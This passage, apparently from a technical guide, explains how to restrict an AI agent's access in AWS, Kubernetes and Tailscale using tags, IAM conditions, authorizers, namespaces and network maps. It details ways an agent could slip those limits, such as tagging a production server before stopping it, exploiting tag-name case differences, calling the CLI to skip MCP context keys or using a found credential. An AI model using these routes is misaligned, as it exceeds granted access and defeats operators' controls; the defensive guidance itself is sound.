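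The operator could withhold DescribeInstances and give the agent the identifiers of its servers instead. The identifier in AWS's example has 17 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations, so an agent could not realistically guess db-prod's. But the operator would also have to withhold related operations such as DescribeVolumes, which lists the server each storage volume is attached to. And somebody would have to update the agent's list whenever a server was replaced, and avoiding that work was a main reason for using tags.

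### Keeping other servers off the list

The most reliable remedy is to put the agent's servers in a separate AWS account. A role in that account lists only that account's servers, so db-prod no longer appears, even without a filter. This works even if nobody tags db-prod correctly.

Separate accounts take more work to set up and run. Each needs its own roles and policies, and engineers have to connect the accounts wherever the agent's servers use a network or database in another one. Existing servers are hard to move between accounts, so the approach suits new systems best, as deGraaf advises. It is also less flexible than tagging, because an engineer who wants to let the agent manage one more server has to rebuild it in the agent's account. The separation fails if the agent's role can assume a role in the production account.

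Regions offer a simpler but weaker boundary. AWS's *Example policies to control access the Amazon EC2 API* includes a rule that denies every EC2 operation outside Frankfurt. It also blocks listing servers in other regions, because it checks the region a request is sent to and needs no information about individual servers. A company with production in Frankfurt and the agent's servers in Ireland could use a similar rule to hide production from the agent. However, the distance would slow traffic between the servers, and the agent could still see any production server later launched in Ireland.

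A third remedy is to leave the servers where they are and put a filtering tool server between the agent and AWS. The tool server has its own credential, which can list everything. When the agent asks for a list, the tool server calls DescribeInstances and returns only the servers tagged managed=agent. It can also give the same "not found" reply for db-prod as for a server that never existed.

Like Railway's MCP server, this design works only if the agent has no other route to the provider. If the agent can read the tool server's credential, it can list everything. The tool server also needs to use a restricted role when it stops servers. Otherwise, it becomes a confused deputy and will stop any server the agent names.

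Operators who run their own tool server must patch it, check the outside code it depends on and make sure nobody has altered it. They also have to write a filter for each operation they offer. The general-purpose MCP server that AWS runs reaches more than 15,000 operations, so a filtering server would in practice offer only a small selection.

AWS treats filtering as the weaker choice in a similar case. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes sales and finance staff using the same agent to search a shared document store. A filter on the documents' metadata (descriptive labels much like tags) limits the results to the employee's department. AWS notes that this filter works at the application layer. For stricter isolation, it recommends a separate document store for each department, with IAM policies controlling access.

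### What a missing tag does to a condition

Servers without tags are common, so it matters how a condition treats them. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, a comparison with a missing tag generally does not match, so a condition that requires a match is false and one that requires a non-match is true. Kubernetes treats "not equal" the same way. The table applies this rule and its exceptions to a server that lacks the tag.

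| Condition | Result if the tag is missing | Effect in an allow statement | Effect in a deny statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| StringEquals | false | grants nothing | does not deny |
| StringNotEquals | true | grants access | denies |
| StringEqualsIfExists | true | grants access | denies |
| StringNotEqualsIfExists | true | grants access | denies |
| ForAllValues:StringEquals | true | grants access | denies |
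| ForAnyValue:StringEquals | false | grants nothing | does not deny |
| Null set to "true" (the tag must be absent) | true | grants access | denies |
| Null set to "false" (the tag must be present) | false | grants nothing | does not deny |

No condition operator is safe in both allow and deny rules. StringEquals keeps an untagged server out of an allow rule, but it also keeps the server out of a deny rule, where the administrator may have wanted it included. StringNotEquals includes the untagged server in both kinds of rule.

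The IfExists forms skip the comparison when the tag or other attribute is missing. AWS illustrates their use with a policy that should let users launch only certain types of server. Launching a server also involves a disk image, a key pair and network settings, none of which has a server type. With the ordinary operator, the condition is false for those resources, so users cannot launch anything. IfExists tests the type only where there is one, so users can launch the permitted types. But if someone uses IfExists the same way in an allow rule for tags, the rule will grant access to every untagged server.

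ForAllValues is easy to misread. It compares a set of values in the request, V, with a set of values in the policy, P:

ForAllValues is true if every v in V matches some p in P

ForAnyValue is true if at least one v in V matches some p in P

If V is empty, ForAllValues is true because no member can fail its test, and ForAnyValue is false because no member can pass its test. AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* advises against using either operator on a resource's tag, which can have only one value, because the resulting policy may be too permissive. The operators are meant for attributes with several values, such as the list of tag names in a request. Even for these attributes, AWS recommends adding a Null condition set to "false" so that the statement fails when the list is missing.

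AWS's documentation is not entirely consistent on this point. A worked example in *IAM JSON policy elements* shows no match for a missing value under ForAllValues:StringNotLike, but the text on the same page gives the opposite rule. Operators who depend on this behaviour should test it with an untagged resource.

### Allow rules against deny rules

An operator can allow the agent to stop only servers with the right tag, or allow it to stop any server and then deny those with the wrong tag. The next table shows which of the five servers the agent could stop under the allow rule and under two versions of the deny rule.

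| Server | Tags | Allow if managed equals agent | Deny if env equals production | Deny if managed does not equal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| web-1 | managed=agent | can stop | can stop | can stop |
| web-2 | managed=agent | can stop | can stop | can stop |
| db-prod | env=production | refused | refused | refused |
| cache-1 | none | refused | can stop | refused |
| test-1 | managed=Agent | refused | can stop | refused |

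Suppose cache-1 holds the production website's login sessions and nobody has tagged it. When IAM evaluates the first deny rule, it finds no "env" tag, so StringEquals is false and the deny statement does not apply. The broad permission then lets the agent stop a production server.

AWS's introductory example is a policy of this kind, which lets users terminate instances but denies the action if an instance is tagged environment=production. It can be an extra safeguard for people who otherwise know what they are doing. If it is the only limit on an agent, the agent can terminate any production server that is untagged or tagged incorrectly.

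The second deny rule produces the same scope as the allow rule, because StringNotEquals is true for a missing tag. The deny rule also still works if another policy on the role allows the agent to stop all servers, because a deny statement overrides every allow statement. With only the allow rule, the tag condition would no longer limit which servers the agent can stop, because IAM adds allow statements together. An operator who is unsure what other policies are attached to a role can use an allow rule to grant access to servers tagged managed=agent and a deny rule to refuse access to the rest.

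The deny rule must name the operations it covers, such as stopping and terminating. If it covered all EC2 operations, it would also block DescribeInstances, because a listing request has no resource tags, which makes StringNotEquals true. It would also block launches, because the disk image and network settings would need the tag managed=agent too.

### Upper and lower case

IAM treats case differently in a tag's name and in its value. Under StringEquals, values are case-sensitive, so the allow rule leaves out test-1. An operator who wants to accept both spellings can use StringEqualsIgnoreCase.

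AWS ignores case in tag names when it evaluates conditions, so a server tagged Managed=agent would also match the rule. But EC2 treats names that differ only in case as separate tags, so db-prod could have both env=production and Env=test. A condition on "env" would then match only one of them, and AWS does not specify which. An operator could not be sure that a rule protecting production would apply to db-prod.

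The difference also lets an agent get around some restrictions on tagging. Suppose an operator tries to stop the agent from writing the "managed" tag by denying any tagging request whose list of tag names includes "managed". IAM compares the names in that list as values, so the comparison is case-sensitive and the rule doesn't block a request to write "Managed". Once db-prod has the tag Managed=agent, the condition that protects it accepts the capitalised name. The operator can prevent this by ignoring case in the deny rule or by denying all tagging.

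### Who may write the tags

An agent that can write tags freely can stop db-prod with two requests. It calls CreateTags to add managed=agent to the server, then calls StopInstances, which IAM allows because the server now has the right tag. AWS warns of this and recommends that operators consider denying users permission to add or remove the tags that control their access.

Which tag operation is more dangerous depends on the rule. Under "allow if managed equals agent", the agent can widen its scope by adding a tag, while deleting one only shrinks it. Under "deny if env equals production", the agent can expose db-prod by deleting its "env" tag or changing the value to "test".

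The simplest remedy is to deny CreateTags and DeleteTags to the agent's role. An AWS support article combines this denial with a policy that allows all EC2 operations on servers tagged with the user's name. A tag condition on CreateTags should already prevent the attack, because IAM checks the tags db-prod had before the request, and managed=agent is not among them. The explicit denial is still useful in case another policy on the role allows tagging without a condition.

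An agent that is denied all tagging could launch servers that it can't stop. EC2 requires the CreateTags permission even when the caller adds tags as part of a launch, so the agent can launch only untagged servers. These fall outside its scope and could run up charges.

AWS offers a narrower rule for this case, which lets the agent tag a server while creating it but not tag an existing one. The policy allows CreateTags only when the attribute ec2:CreateAction equals RunInstances. EC2 uses this attribute to record the operation that led to a tagging request, and RunInstances is the operation that launches servers. A second condition can make the launch fail unless the request includes the tag managed=agent. The agent's scope can then grow only by servers it creates.

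Launches need other limits too. If the agent can start a server from any disk image, it could use one made from db-prod and get a copy of the production data inside its own scope. The AWS examples show how to restrict launches to named images or small server types. An operator can also require the agent to use a launch template, which sets the image, network and tags in advance, and forbid it from overriding those settings.

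In at least one case, callers can avoid a tag requirement by supplying no tags. Launching a Spot Instance, which is spare EC2 capacity sold at a discount, can create a separate Spot request with its own tags. If the caller leaves that request untagged, EC2 does not evaluate the policy for it, so a rule that requires a particular tag on Spot requests restricts only callers who supply a tag.

Rules on one role do not help if the agent finds another credential, as the PocketOS agent did. Companies with several AWS accounts can use a service control policy to cap the permissions of users and roles across a whole account. The policy could stop everyone except one deployment role from changing the "managed" tag. An agent that picked up a developer's administrator credential still could not retag db-prod, although it might be able to delete the server directly. Companies can also use tag policies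 to standardise the spelling of tag names and avoid pairs like "stack" and "Stack".

AWS also recommends tagging every role intended for agents, for example with Usage=Agent, so that a central team can find them all. An organisation-wide rule against tagging is safer if it denies everyone except a few named roles. A rule that denied only roles with the agent tag would miss any agent role that nobody had tagged, just as the rule for production missed cache-1.

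### How AWS marks requests that come from agents

Developers often let an agent use their own AWS role. A tag rule on that role would restrict the developer as well as the agent, so AWS needs a way to tell their requests apart. It does this for requests that go through the MCP servers it runs. The main one, the AWS MCP Server, became generally available on 6 May 2026 (AWS, 2026). It lets an agent call any AWS operation through a single tool.

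A user guide from AWS (2026) describes how a request passes through the MCP server. The agent's software signs the request with the developer's credentials. The MCP server verifies the signature, adds two context keys, and forwards the request to the service that controls the resource. That service checks the developer's ordinary IAM policies, which can refer to these keys. The first key, aws:ViaAWSMCPService, is true for any request that came through one of these servers. The second, aws:CalledViaAWSMCP, identifies which server.

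AWS's examples use the keys to let agents read stored files but not delete them. An operator can also combine the keys with tags. For example, a statement could deny StopInstances when aws:ViaAWSMCPService is true and the "managed" tag does not equal "agent". The agent could then stop only web-1 and web-2, while the developer could still use the same role to stop any server. The statement would not shorten the list of servers, because the MCP server forwards listing requests like any other request.

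The keys work only for requests that pass through the MCP server. If the agent runs AWS's command-line program instead, the request goes directly to EC2 without the key, so the deny statement does not apply and the agent has all of the developer's permissions. AWS acknowledges this limit and recommends keeping the role's own permissions narrow and, where possible, removing general tools such as the command line from agents that work with AWS.

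A missing key can also make a rule too strict. In March 2026, AWS published a sample policy intended to let agents manage Kubernetes clusters only through the MCP server built for that purpose. The policy denied requests whenever aws:CalledViaAWSMCP did not equal that server's name. When a person calls the service directly, the key is missing, so StringNotEquals is true under AWS's rule and the policy would have blocked people too. A later version in another AWS post denies requests only if aws:ViaAWSMCPService is also true, which limits the denial to requests from agents.

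During the preview of the AWS MCP Server, customers could block it by denying permissions such as aws-mcp:InvokeMcp. AWS has since retired these permissions, and deny statements that use them no longer have any effect. The user guide has a troubleshooting entry for customers whose old rule "no longer blocks access", but a customer who has not read it may still believe that agents are blocked.

Companies that run their own MCP servers do not get the context keys. Their servers can instead attach session tags, such as AccessType=AI, when they assume a role, and policies can check for those tags. This is less secure because it depends on the company's own code to add the tag every time. A policy that denies deletion when AccessType equals AI will not restrict a session that lacks the tag. AWS adds the context keys itself on the servers it runs, and callers cannot forge them.

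The keys also help with auditing. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records when a request came through an MCP server. AWS classes these requests as data events, which CloudTrail captures only if the customer has turned on data event logging.

### Narrowing a role for each tool

A tag sets the same limit for everything the agent does, but most tools need much less. A tool that lists servers has no reason to be able to stop them. AWS lets a program reduce a role's permissions for one session by supplying a session policy when it assumes the role. The permissions that result are the overlap of all the policies that apply:

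effective permissions = role policy ∩ session policy ∩ permission boundary ∩ service control policy

A permission boundary is an upper limit that a security team sets on a particular role. A deny statement in any of the four overrides an allow statement in the others. Since the session policy can only remove permissions, a mistake in it cannot give the agent more than the role allows.

In the example, the program could assume the role separately for each tool, using a session policy that allows only DescribeInstances for the listing tool and only StopInstances for the stopping tool. The stopping tool's policy could also name a single server. If a user asks the agent to restart web-1, the session for that task can leave out web-2. This is one way to provide the finer limit that Christodorescu and colleagues found missing from standing permissions.

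The session policy adds protection only if the server identifier comes from a source the model does not control, such as a form the user filled in. If the program copies the identifier from the model's tool call, the policy will permit whichever server the tool call specifies, and only the tag condition on the role will protect db-prod.

The agent must also have no access to the program that assumes the role. That program could assume the role without a session policy, so an agent that can run code in the program's environment could give itself the role's full permissions. The role's own policy therefore still needs the tag condition.

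Only companies that can change the code of the agent or its MCP server can use session policies. Developers who use a ready-made agent such as Claude Code can set its role in a configuration file, but they cannot make it request a narrower session for each tool. AWS recommends creating special roles for such agents and putting permission boundaries on those roles. This relies on developers choosing the special role even though their own, broader one is easier to use.

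At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS announced a more direct way to identify agents. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that a service called IAM for Agents will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. According to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, a preview lets companies tell apart agents that share a role and use each agent's identity in access policies. A company could then let one agent stop web-1 and another stop web-2 without giving them separate roles. The preview works only for agents on Elastic Kubernetes Service and Bedrock AgentCore, so it does not cover a coding agent that runs on a developer's laptop with the developer's credentials.

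## Kubernetes: why permissions mostly ignore labels

Engineers can label almost everything in Kubernetes, but its built-in permission system ignores the labels. An administrator can let an agent delete every pod (a running program, or a few that run together) in one part of a cluster, or only pods with certain names, but the built-in system can't limit the agent to pods labelled "managed=agent". This is because Kubernetes checks a caller's permissions before it looks up the object the caller named. An advantage of checking permissions first is that a refusal usually doesn't reveal whether the object exists.

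### The order of a request

All requests go to the API server, the program through which people, agents and Kubernetes' own components read and change the cluster. It handles a request to delete a pod in four steps:

1. Authentication: the API server verifies the caller's credential and returns error 401 if this fails.
2. Authorization: it sends a description of the request to one or more authorizers. If none of them allows the request, it returns error 403, "Forbidden".
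3. Admission: admission controllers, which are further checks on the content of the change, can reject it. When a caller creates or updates an object, they can also alter it.
4. Storage: the API server makes the change in its database, etcd.

Requests that only read data go straight from authorization to storage.

Kubernetes' *Authorization* lists everything an authorizer receives about a request. The list includes the user, the verb (such as get, list or delete), and the object's type, name and namespace, which is a named division of the cluster. It does not include the object's labels. Even Kubernetes' attribute-based access control mode can use only the information on this list.

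The usual authorizer is role-based access control (RBAC). Käldström and Hausler (2025) explain in *Tools and Strategies for Making the Most of Kubernetes Access Control* that RBAC works only on this metadata, and that its rules can allow requests but not deny them. To limit an agent to web-1 and web-2, an administrator has to write both names into a role. Kubernetes often replaces pods and usually generates new names for the replacements, so a list of pod names soon goes out of date.

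Administrators also need to be careful about which verbs they grant, because get, list and watch can all return an object's full contents. If an agent has permission to list secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys, it can read every password in them even without permission to get them.

### The same refusal for real and invented names

Suppose RBAC lets the agent delete only the pods named web-1 and web-2, and the agent tries to delete db-prod. No RBAC rule allows this, so the API server returns 403. It also returns 403 for db-none, a pod that has never existed. The server rejects both requests before looking up the pod, so the agent can't tell from the response or its timing whether db-prod exists.

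The agent still learns that it lacks permission, which can also alert the person supervising it. But RBAC cannot restrict the names of new objects, so an agent that can create pods may discover a hidden pod when it tries a name that is already taken. Operators can also replace or supplement RBAC with their own authorizers, and an authorizer that looks up the object could give different answers for real and invented names.

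### Requiring a selector on lists

The Kubernetes Enhancement Proposal *KEP-4601* (2024) made labels usable in some permission decisions without changing the order of the steps. Callers could already filter list, watch and deletecollection requests with label selectors and with field selectors, which match properties such as an object's name. A watch request reports changes as they happen, and a deletecollection request deletes every object that matches. The API server now includes these selectors in its description of the request. The feature has been stable since Kubernetes 1.34.

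The authorizer receives the labels the caller asked for, but still not the labels on any object. If it allows the request, the API server returns only objects that match. An authorizer can refuse any list request that lacks the filter, whereas on AWS an agent could choose whether to filter its list of servers.

RBAC cannot use selectors to decide access, because the proposal deliberately left out a built-in authorizer for them. To use selectors this way, the operator has to run a webhook authorizer, a separate service that the API server queries, and not every Kubernetes distribution allows one.

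Suppose that the five resources from the earlier examples are pods and that a webhook lets the agent list them only with the selector managed=agent. A permitted request works as follows:

1. The agent asks for a list of pods with the selector managed=agent.
2. The API server parses the selector and sends the webhook the user, the verb, the type of object and one requirement: the key "managed" must have a value in the set {agent}.
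3. The webhook finds the requirement that it expects and allows the request.
4. The API server returns web-1 and web-2.

The webhook refuses the request if the agent omits the selector. It can safely allow "managed=agent and tier=web", because a pod must meet every requirement and adding one can only shorten the list. It has to refuse "managed is agent or staff", which could return pods outside the agent's scope.

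KEP-4601 does not add selectors to get requests. To read one pod, an agent can instead send a list request with the label selector and a filter for the pod's name. The table shows the replies if the webhook lets the agent read pods only this way.

| The agent's request | web-1 | db-prod | db-none |
|---|---|---|---|
| List with managed=agent and this name | web-1 | empty list | empty list |
| List with this name only | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
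| Get by name | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

db-prod and db-none get the same reply in every row. But many ready-made tools fetch objects with ordinary get requests, which fail here even for web-1, so either the tools or the agent's instructions have to change.

The same method works for deletion. The webhook can allow deletecollection requests that select managed=agent, and the agent can add a name filter to delete one pod. But if the agent omits the name filter, it deletes every pod in its scope.

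### What happens with old or badly ordered authorizers

A webhook written before this feature ignores the selector. It treats the agent's request as one for all pods and refuses it unless the agent may list them all. The agent then has less access than the operator intended. KEP-4601 applies the same reasoning to selector operators that a webhook does not recognise. Ignoring a requirement makes a request look broader than it is, so the only possible error is an unnecessary refusal.

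If the webhook and the API server interpreted a selector differently, the webhook might approve a narrow list while the API server returned a wider one. To prevent this, the API server parses the selector and sends the webhook the result instead of the original text.

The order of authorizers matters because Kubernetes consults them in sequence, and the first to allow or deny a request settles it. If RBAC comes first and one of the agent's roles allows it to list all pods, Kubernetes never consults the webhook that checks for the label selector. An operator can prevent this by putting the webhook first and having it explicitly deny requests without the selector. If the webhook returns "no opinion" instead, the decision passes to RBAC.

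The operator also chooses what happens when the webhook is unavailable. With the setting "Deny", the API server refuses the request, while with "NoOpinion" it passes the request to the next authorizer, which might allow it. By default, the API server caches a webhook's approval for five minutes, so a change to the webhook's policy may not take effect at once. A change to a pod's labels doesn't have this delay, because the API server applies the selector to the labels themselves.

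Kubernetes uses required selectors for its own components. Each machine runs a program called the kubelet, which starts and monitors the pods there. Kubernetes now refuses a kubelet's request to list pods unless the request includes a filter for that kubelet's own machine. KEP-4601 warns that this could break other programs that use a kubelet's credential to list all pods, and recommends giving them their own credentials.

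### When a pod loses its label

An agent can also watch the pods in its scope. If an engineer removes the managed=agent label from web-1 while the agent is watching, the API server compares the pod before and after the change. Because the pod no longer matches the selector, the server reports it to the agent as deleted, even though it is still running. The report contains the pod's previous contents, so the agent does not see the new labels.

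A careful agent might still be able to tell a label change from a real deletion or creation. When someone deletes a pod, Kubernetes usually marks it as terminating first, and the watch reports that change before the deletion. A pod that loses its label disappears from the watch without this warning. If a pod gains the label, the watch reports it as newly added, but the pod keeps its original creation time, so the agent can tell that it existed earlier.

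The false report of a deletion is a bigger practical problem than these clues. An agent told to keep two web servers running might create a replacement for web-1, much as Terraform built duplicates of infrastructure missing from its records. An engineer who removes a label to protect a pod from the agent should therefore expect the agent to respond as if the pod had been deleted.

### Checking labels on writes

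Required selectors do not cover ordinary requests to create, update or delete a single object. Administrators can already restrict these with a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, a rule that the API server applies during admission. For example, they can use RBAC to let the agent delete any pod, then write a policy that rejects a deletion unless the stored pod has the label managed=agent.

Käldström (2025), in *KEP-5681*, objects that this approach grants too much and relies on a separate policy to take back the excess. The administrator must activate the policy before granting the role, and revoke the role before removing the policy. If someone deletes only the policy, the agent can delete any pod. Kubernetes 1.37 later reduced this last risk by adding beta support for loading such policies from files on disk, where callers cannot change them through the API server (Kubernetes, 2026).

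KEP-5681 proposes to put the whole rule in the authorizer. It uses partial evaluation, which means working out as much of a rule as possible before all the data is available. In this example, the rule is:

user is "agent" AND verb is "delete" AND type is "pods" AND the stored pod has managed=agent

When the agent asks to delete web-1, the authorizer can confirm that the first three parts are true but not the fourth, so it returns the fourth as a condition. The API server then continues to admission, where the stored pod is available, and a built-in admission controller checks the condition. Web-1 has the label, so the API server deletes it.

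If a user with no permissions sends the same request, the first part is false, so the whole rule is false. The authorizer refuses immediately, without waiting for the pod's labels. If another rule lets an administrator delete any pod, the authorizer allows that request immediately too.

When an agent updates an object, the condition needs to check both the stored version and the new one. If it checked only the new version, the agent could add managed=agent to db-prod in the same request that changed it, and the new version would pass. Letting an agent write its own tags on AWS creates the same weakness. If the condition checked only the stored version, the agent could take web-1 out of scope by removing its label.

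Callers can ask Kubernetes what conditions apply to them. An agent could use the answer to avoid requests that will fail, but it would also learn which label controls its access. Käldström advises against relying on secret conditions because users can often work them out from the objects they can see. To keep a condition secret, an authorizer can return an opaque name such as "policy16" and evaluate the condition itself.

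The proposal could also help limit agents that act in a person's name. An authorizer could let the account ai-agent-foo impersonate the user lucas only if the account also joins a group called ai-agent-foo. Administrators could then deny that group certain operations, so the agent would have less power than lucas.

Operators should check whether their version includes conditional authorization. Käldström first planned an alpha release for version 1.36, but the code was still in review in March (Láznička and Käldström, *SIG Auth*, 2026). Developers merged the first part in May, targeting version 1.37 (Last Week in Kubernetes Development, *Week Ending May 10, 2026*, 2026). Draft documentation for 1.37 marks the feature as alpha and off by default, but the release announcement does not mention it. The feature also needs a webhook authorizer that can return conditions, because the built-in authorizers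 do not.

### How conditions reveal hidden objects

Conditional authorization can reveal which pods exist, which the older order of authorizing a request before looking up the pod helps to hide. If the agent asks to delete db-prod, the API server has to find the pod before it can check the condition, and then refuses the request. If the agent asks to delete db-none, which doesn't exist, the server returns "not found". An admission policy has the same weakness.

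| How the operator limits deletion | web-1 | db-prod | db-none |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBAC role that names web-1 and web-2 | deleted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Broad RBAC role and an admission policy | deleted | refused by the policy | not found |
| Conditional authorization | deleted | refused by the condition | not found |
| Deletecollection with a required selector and a name filter | deleted | nothing matches | nothing matches |

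An operator who wants to use labels and hide other pods could choose the option in the last row, but this risks deleting every pod in the scope. Conditional authorization reduces that risk because each request names one pod.

### Why authorizers do not see the object

Käldström gives several reasons for withholding object data from authorizers. Some requests have no object attached. Decoding an object takes memory and processor time, so anyone could slow the API server by sending large objects, even without permission to store them. Admission controllers may also change the object several times after authorization, so the authorizer could judge a version that Kubernetes never stores. Sending objects to every authorizer would also slow down requests.

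The remaining reason concerns consistency. An authorizer should always give the same answer to the same request under the same policies:

authorize(request metadata, policies) = decision

The authorization function does not take the objects in the database as input, so a refusal under RBAC cannot reveal whether db-prod exists. KEP-5681 keeps the function but adds "conditional" as a possible decision, and leaves the part of the check that depends on stored objects until admission.

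Reads never reach admission, so Kubernetes has no step after authorization where it could check a condition. If an authorizer returns a condition for a list request, the API server refuses the request. This also affects some requests that operators might group with writes. For example, reading a pod's logs skips admission and can't have a condition, although running a command inside the pod goes through admission and can.

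Käldström sketches how a later proposal might extend conditions to reads. The API server would allow a list request only if it could prove that

for every possible object o, if o matches the caller's selector, then o satisfies the conditions

Without looking at any stored object, a program called a solver could search for a possible object that matches a selector but doesn't meet the condition. If the condition is managed=agent, the selector "env is not production" fails because it would match a pod with no labels.

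The API server could also add the permitted selector automatically. An agent that asked for all pods would then receive web-1 and web-2, and ordinary list requests would work without special instructions. This design is not part of KEP-5681, but it would be closer to the strictest form of tag-scoped access than anything in that proposal.

### Namespaces and filtering proxies

A namespace gives an operator much of the same protection without labels or a webhook. The operator can put web-1 and web-2 in a namespace called agent-work and give the agent an RBAC role that applies only there. The agent can then list and get everything in agent-work. New pods in the namespace are in scope without anyone updating a list of names. A request for db-prod in another namespace returns 403, whether or not the pod exists.

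Names need to be unique only within a namespace, so the agent could create its own db-prod in agent-work without finding out that another one exists elsewhere.

Namespaces are less flexible than labels. Each pod belongs to one namespace, and engineers have to recreate the pod to move it to another. Some objects, including the cluster's machines, do not belong to any namespace. A namespace also does not isolate the network by itself, so an agent that can run commands in a pod may be able to look up and connect to a database in another namespace unless the operator adds network rules.

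A namespace is usually a better boundary than a label if the agent can create pods. Kubernetes warns that anyone who can run arbitrary pods in a namespace may be able to mount its secrets and storage volumes and use its service accounts, which are identities for programs. Suppose the agent shares a namespace with db-prod and may create pods labelled managed=agent. It could create one that mounts db-prod's password or data, and a rule that checks only the new pod's label would allow this. The operator would also need to restrict what the pod can mount and which account it uses, or keep db-prod in a different namespace.

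A filtering proxy, like the filtering tool server for AWS, suits operators who need label-based access but cannot move their pods. When the agent requests a list, the proxy adds the label selector managed=agent. When the agent requests one pod, the proxy can send a list request with that selector and a name filter, then return the pod or "not found". Tools that rely on get requests still work, and the agent receives the same error for db-prod and db-none.

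As on AWS, the filter has to cover every kind of request. On Kubernetes, that includes watches, logs and commands that run inside a pod. Writes are harder to make safe because an engineer might remove a pod's label after the proxy reads it but before the proxy forwards a deletion. Conditional authorization avoids this problem because the API server checks the stored pod as part of the deletion.

A proxy with a credential for the whole cluster can also become a confused deputy if its filter has a bug. For reads, the operator can avoid this by using KEP-4601 to have a webhook authorizer require the managed=agent selector on the proxy's own requests. If the proxy omits the selector, the API server refuses the request instead of returning every pod.

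## Tailscale: a private network that withholds the address of what a device may not reach

AWS and Kubernetes receive an agent's request and then decide how to answer it, so an operator has to check what each answer reveals. Tailscale, a company that provides private networks, can keep the agent's machine from learning where to send the request. A Tailscale network, or tailnet, connects a customer's laptops, servers and containers through encrypted links. Each device receives a list of its peers, which normally includes only devices it has some permission to communicate with.

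### How a device learns about its peers

Tailscale (2021) describes how a device joins a network and finds the others:

1. When someone signs in a device, the Tailscale software on it creates a private key, which stays on the device, and a public key, which it sends to a coordination server.
2. The server links the public key to an identity, which is either a user or one or more tags.
3. The server works out from the customer's policy file which devices may communicate, and sends each device a network map. The map contains the public keys of the device's peers, along with rules about which peers may connect to it and on which ports.
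4. The devices use these keys to open encrypted tunnels directly to each other. The receiving device checks each incoming connection against its own rules.

According to Tailscale's *Control and data planes*, the server stores every device's public key but gives a device only the keys of those it may access. Tailscale calls removing the other devices from the map "netmap trimming".

Suppose an agent runs on a machine called agent-1, whose map omits db-prod. Agent-1 has no name, address or key for db-prod, so it can't open a tunnel to it over the tailnet. Because db-prod never receives a request, it never sends a refusal whose wording or timing could reveal that it exists. Guessing the address does not help without the key. An agent with full control of agent-1 could alter the Tailscale software there, but db-prod has not received agent-1's key either and would not accept a tunnel from it.

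Each device keeps a connection open to the coordination server, so policy changes usually take effect almost immediately. A device cut off from the server by a network failure can keep using old keys for a few hours.

### Which devices the agent's machine sees

Tailscale's tags have no values, so managed=agent from the earlier examples becomes tag:managed. The agent's machine needs a tag too, because the rule has to identify both ends of a connection. This policy lets the agent log in to the servers it manages:

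```
{
  "tagOwners": {
    "tag:agent": [], "tag:managed": [],
    "tag:production": [], "tag:monitoring": []
  },
  "grants": [
    { "src": ["tag:agent"],
      "dst": ["tag:managed"],
      "ip": ["tcp:22"] }
  ]
}
```

The first part defines the tags. The second allows devices tagged tag:agent to connect to port 22, the usual port for remote login, on devices tagged tag:managed. No other rule exists, so Tailscale denies all other connections.

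Let C(x, y) be true if the policy lets device x connect to device y on at least one port. Apart from devices that route traffic for others, the devices that a machine a can see are

visible(a) = { d : C(a, d), or C(d, a), or a and d belong to the same user }

C(agent-1, web-1) is true, so agent-1 can see web-1. No rule allows a connection between agent-1 and db-prod in either direction. The last condition is also false, because tagged devices do not belong to any user, so the server leaves db-prod off the map. The table shows the results for the five earlier resources and a monitoring server under three policies.

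| Device | Identity | Default policy | The policy above | The policy above plus a monitoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| web-1, web-2 | tag:managed | can connect | can connect | can connect |
| test-1 | tag:Managed | can connect | can connect | can connect |
| db-prod | tag:production | can connect | hidden | hidden |
| cache-1 | signed in as Alice | can connect | hidden | hidden |
| monitor-1 | tag:monitoring | can connect | hidden | visible, but cannot connect |

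Tailscale ignores case in tag names, so the capital letter that kept test-1 out of scope on Kubernetes and AWS makes no difference here. A misspelling such as tag:manged would fail unless an administrator had defined a tag with that name. Cache-1 is untagged and belongs to Alice, the engineer who signed it in. The policy does not let the agent's machine connect to her devices.

Tailscale's rules are less expressive than those of Kubernetes or AWS. Tailscale's *Group devices with tags* explains that a rule cannot require two tags at once. If somebody gives db-prod both tag:production and tag:managed, the agent can connect to it, because either tag is enough to match a rule. Operators who need a narrower group must create a combined tag, such as tag:prod-database. Rules can only allow connections, so an operator cannot add one that denies access to production regardless of other rules.

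### Why some devices stay visible

Tailscale's *What devices can connect to or know mine?* warns that a new tailnet's default policy lets all devices connect to each other, and therefore see each other. Adding the agent's rule does not change this until somebody removes the default rule. According to Tailscale's *ACL policy examples*, which uses the older rule syntax, an empty list of rules denies every connection. Leaving out the rules section restores the default, so an engineer who deletes the section to cut off all access would instead open the whole network.

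Devices signed in as the same user also stay visible to each other, even if the policy does not let them connect. Tailscale does this to support Taildrop, its file-sharing feature. If Alice signs in the agent's machine with her own account, the agent can see her laptop, her phone and cache-1. Tailscale's *Syntax reference for the tailnet policy file* says Taildrop works between a user's devices regardless of the access rules, so the agent might also be able to send files to those devices.

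The third exception is harder to avoid. A device can see every device that may connect to it, even if it may not connect back, because both ends need each other's keys to set up a tunnel. Suppose monitor-1 checks every machine for faults. *ACL policy examples* includes a policy that lets such a server connect to all devices on ports 80, 443 and 9100. Since those devices include agent-1, the coordination server has to put monitor-1 on agent-1's map. The agent then learns monitor-1's name and address, although monitor-1 will refuse its connections.

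This reveals a valuable target, because monitor-1 can reach db-prod and every other machine. The agent may also be able to influence monitor-1 without connecting to it. When monitor-1 requests data from agent-1, an agent that controls agent-1 can choose the reply, which could exploit a bug in the monitoring software.

To hide monitor-1, the operator has to replace the wildcard with a list of tags that omits tag:agent, and then needs another way to monitor the agent's machine. The monitoring example in Tailscale's *Grant examples*, which uses the newer syntax, already lets the server reach only devices tagged tag:logging. Engineers' laptops present the same problem, because the agent can see any laptop from which an engineer may connect to agent-1.

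A Tailscale user asked about this exception in the forum thread *Why does "tailscale ping" bypass acls?*. The user had written a rule that let untrusted devices connect only to each other. Ordinary connections to other devices failed, but the "tailscale ping" command, which tests whether two devices can set up a tunnel, still worked. This happened because a second rule let the user's account connect to everything, so Tailscale had to give the untrusted devices information about the user's devices. An agent could use the same command to check whether monitor-1 is online.

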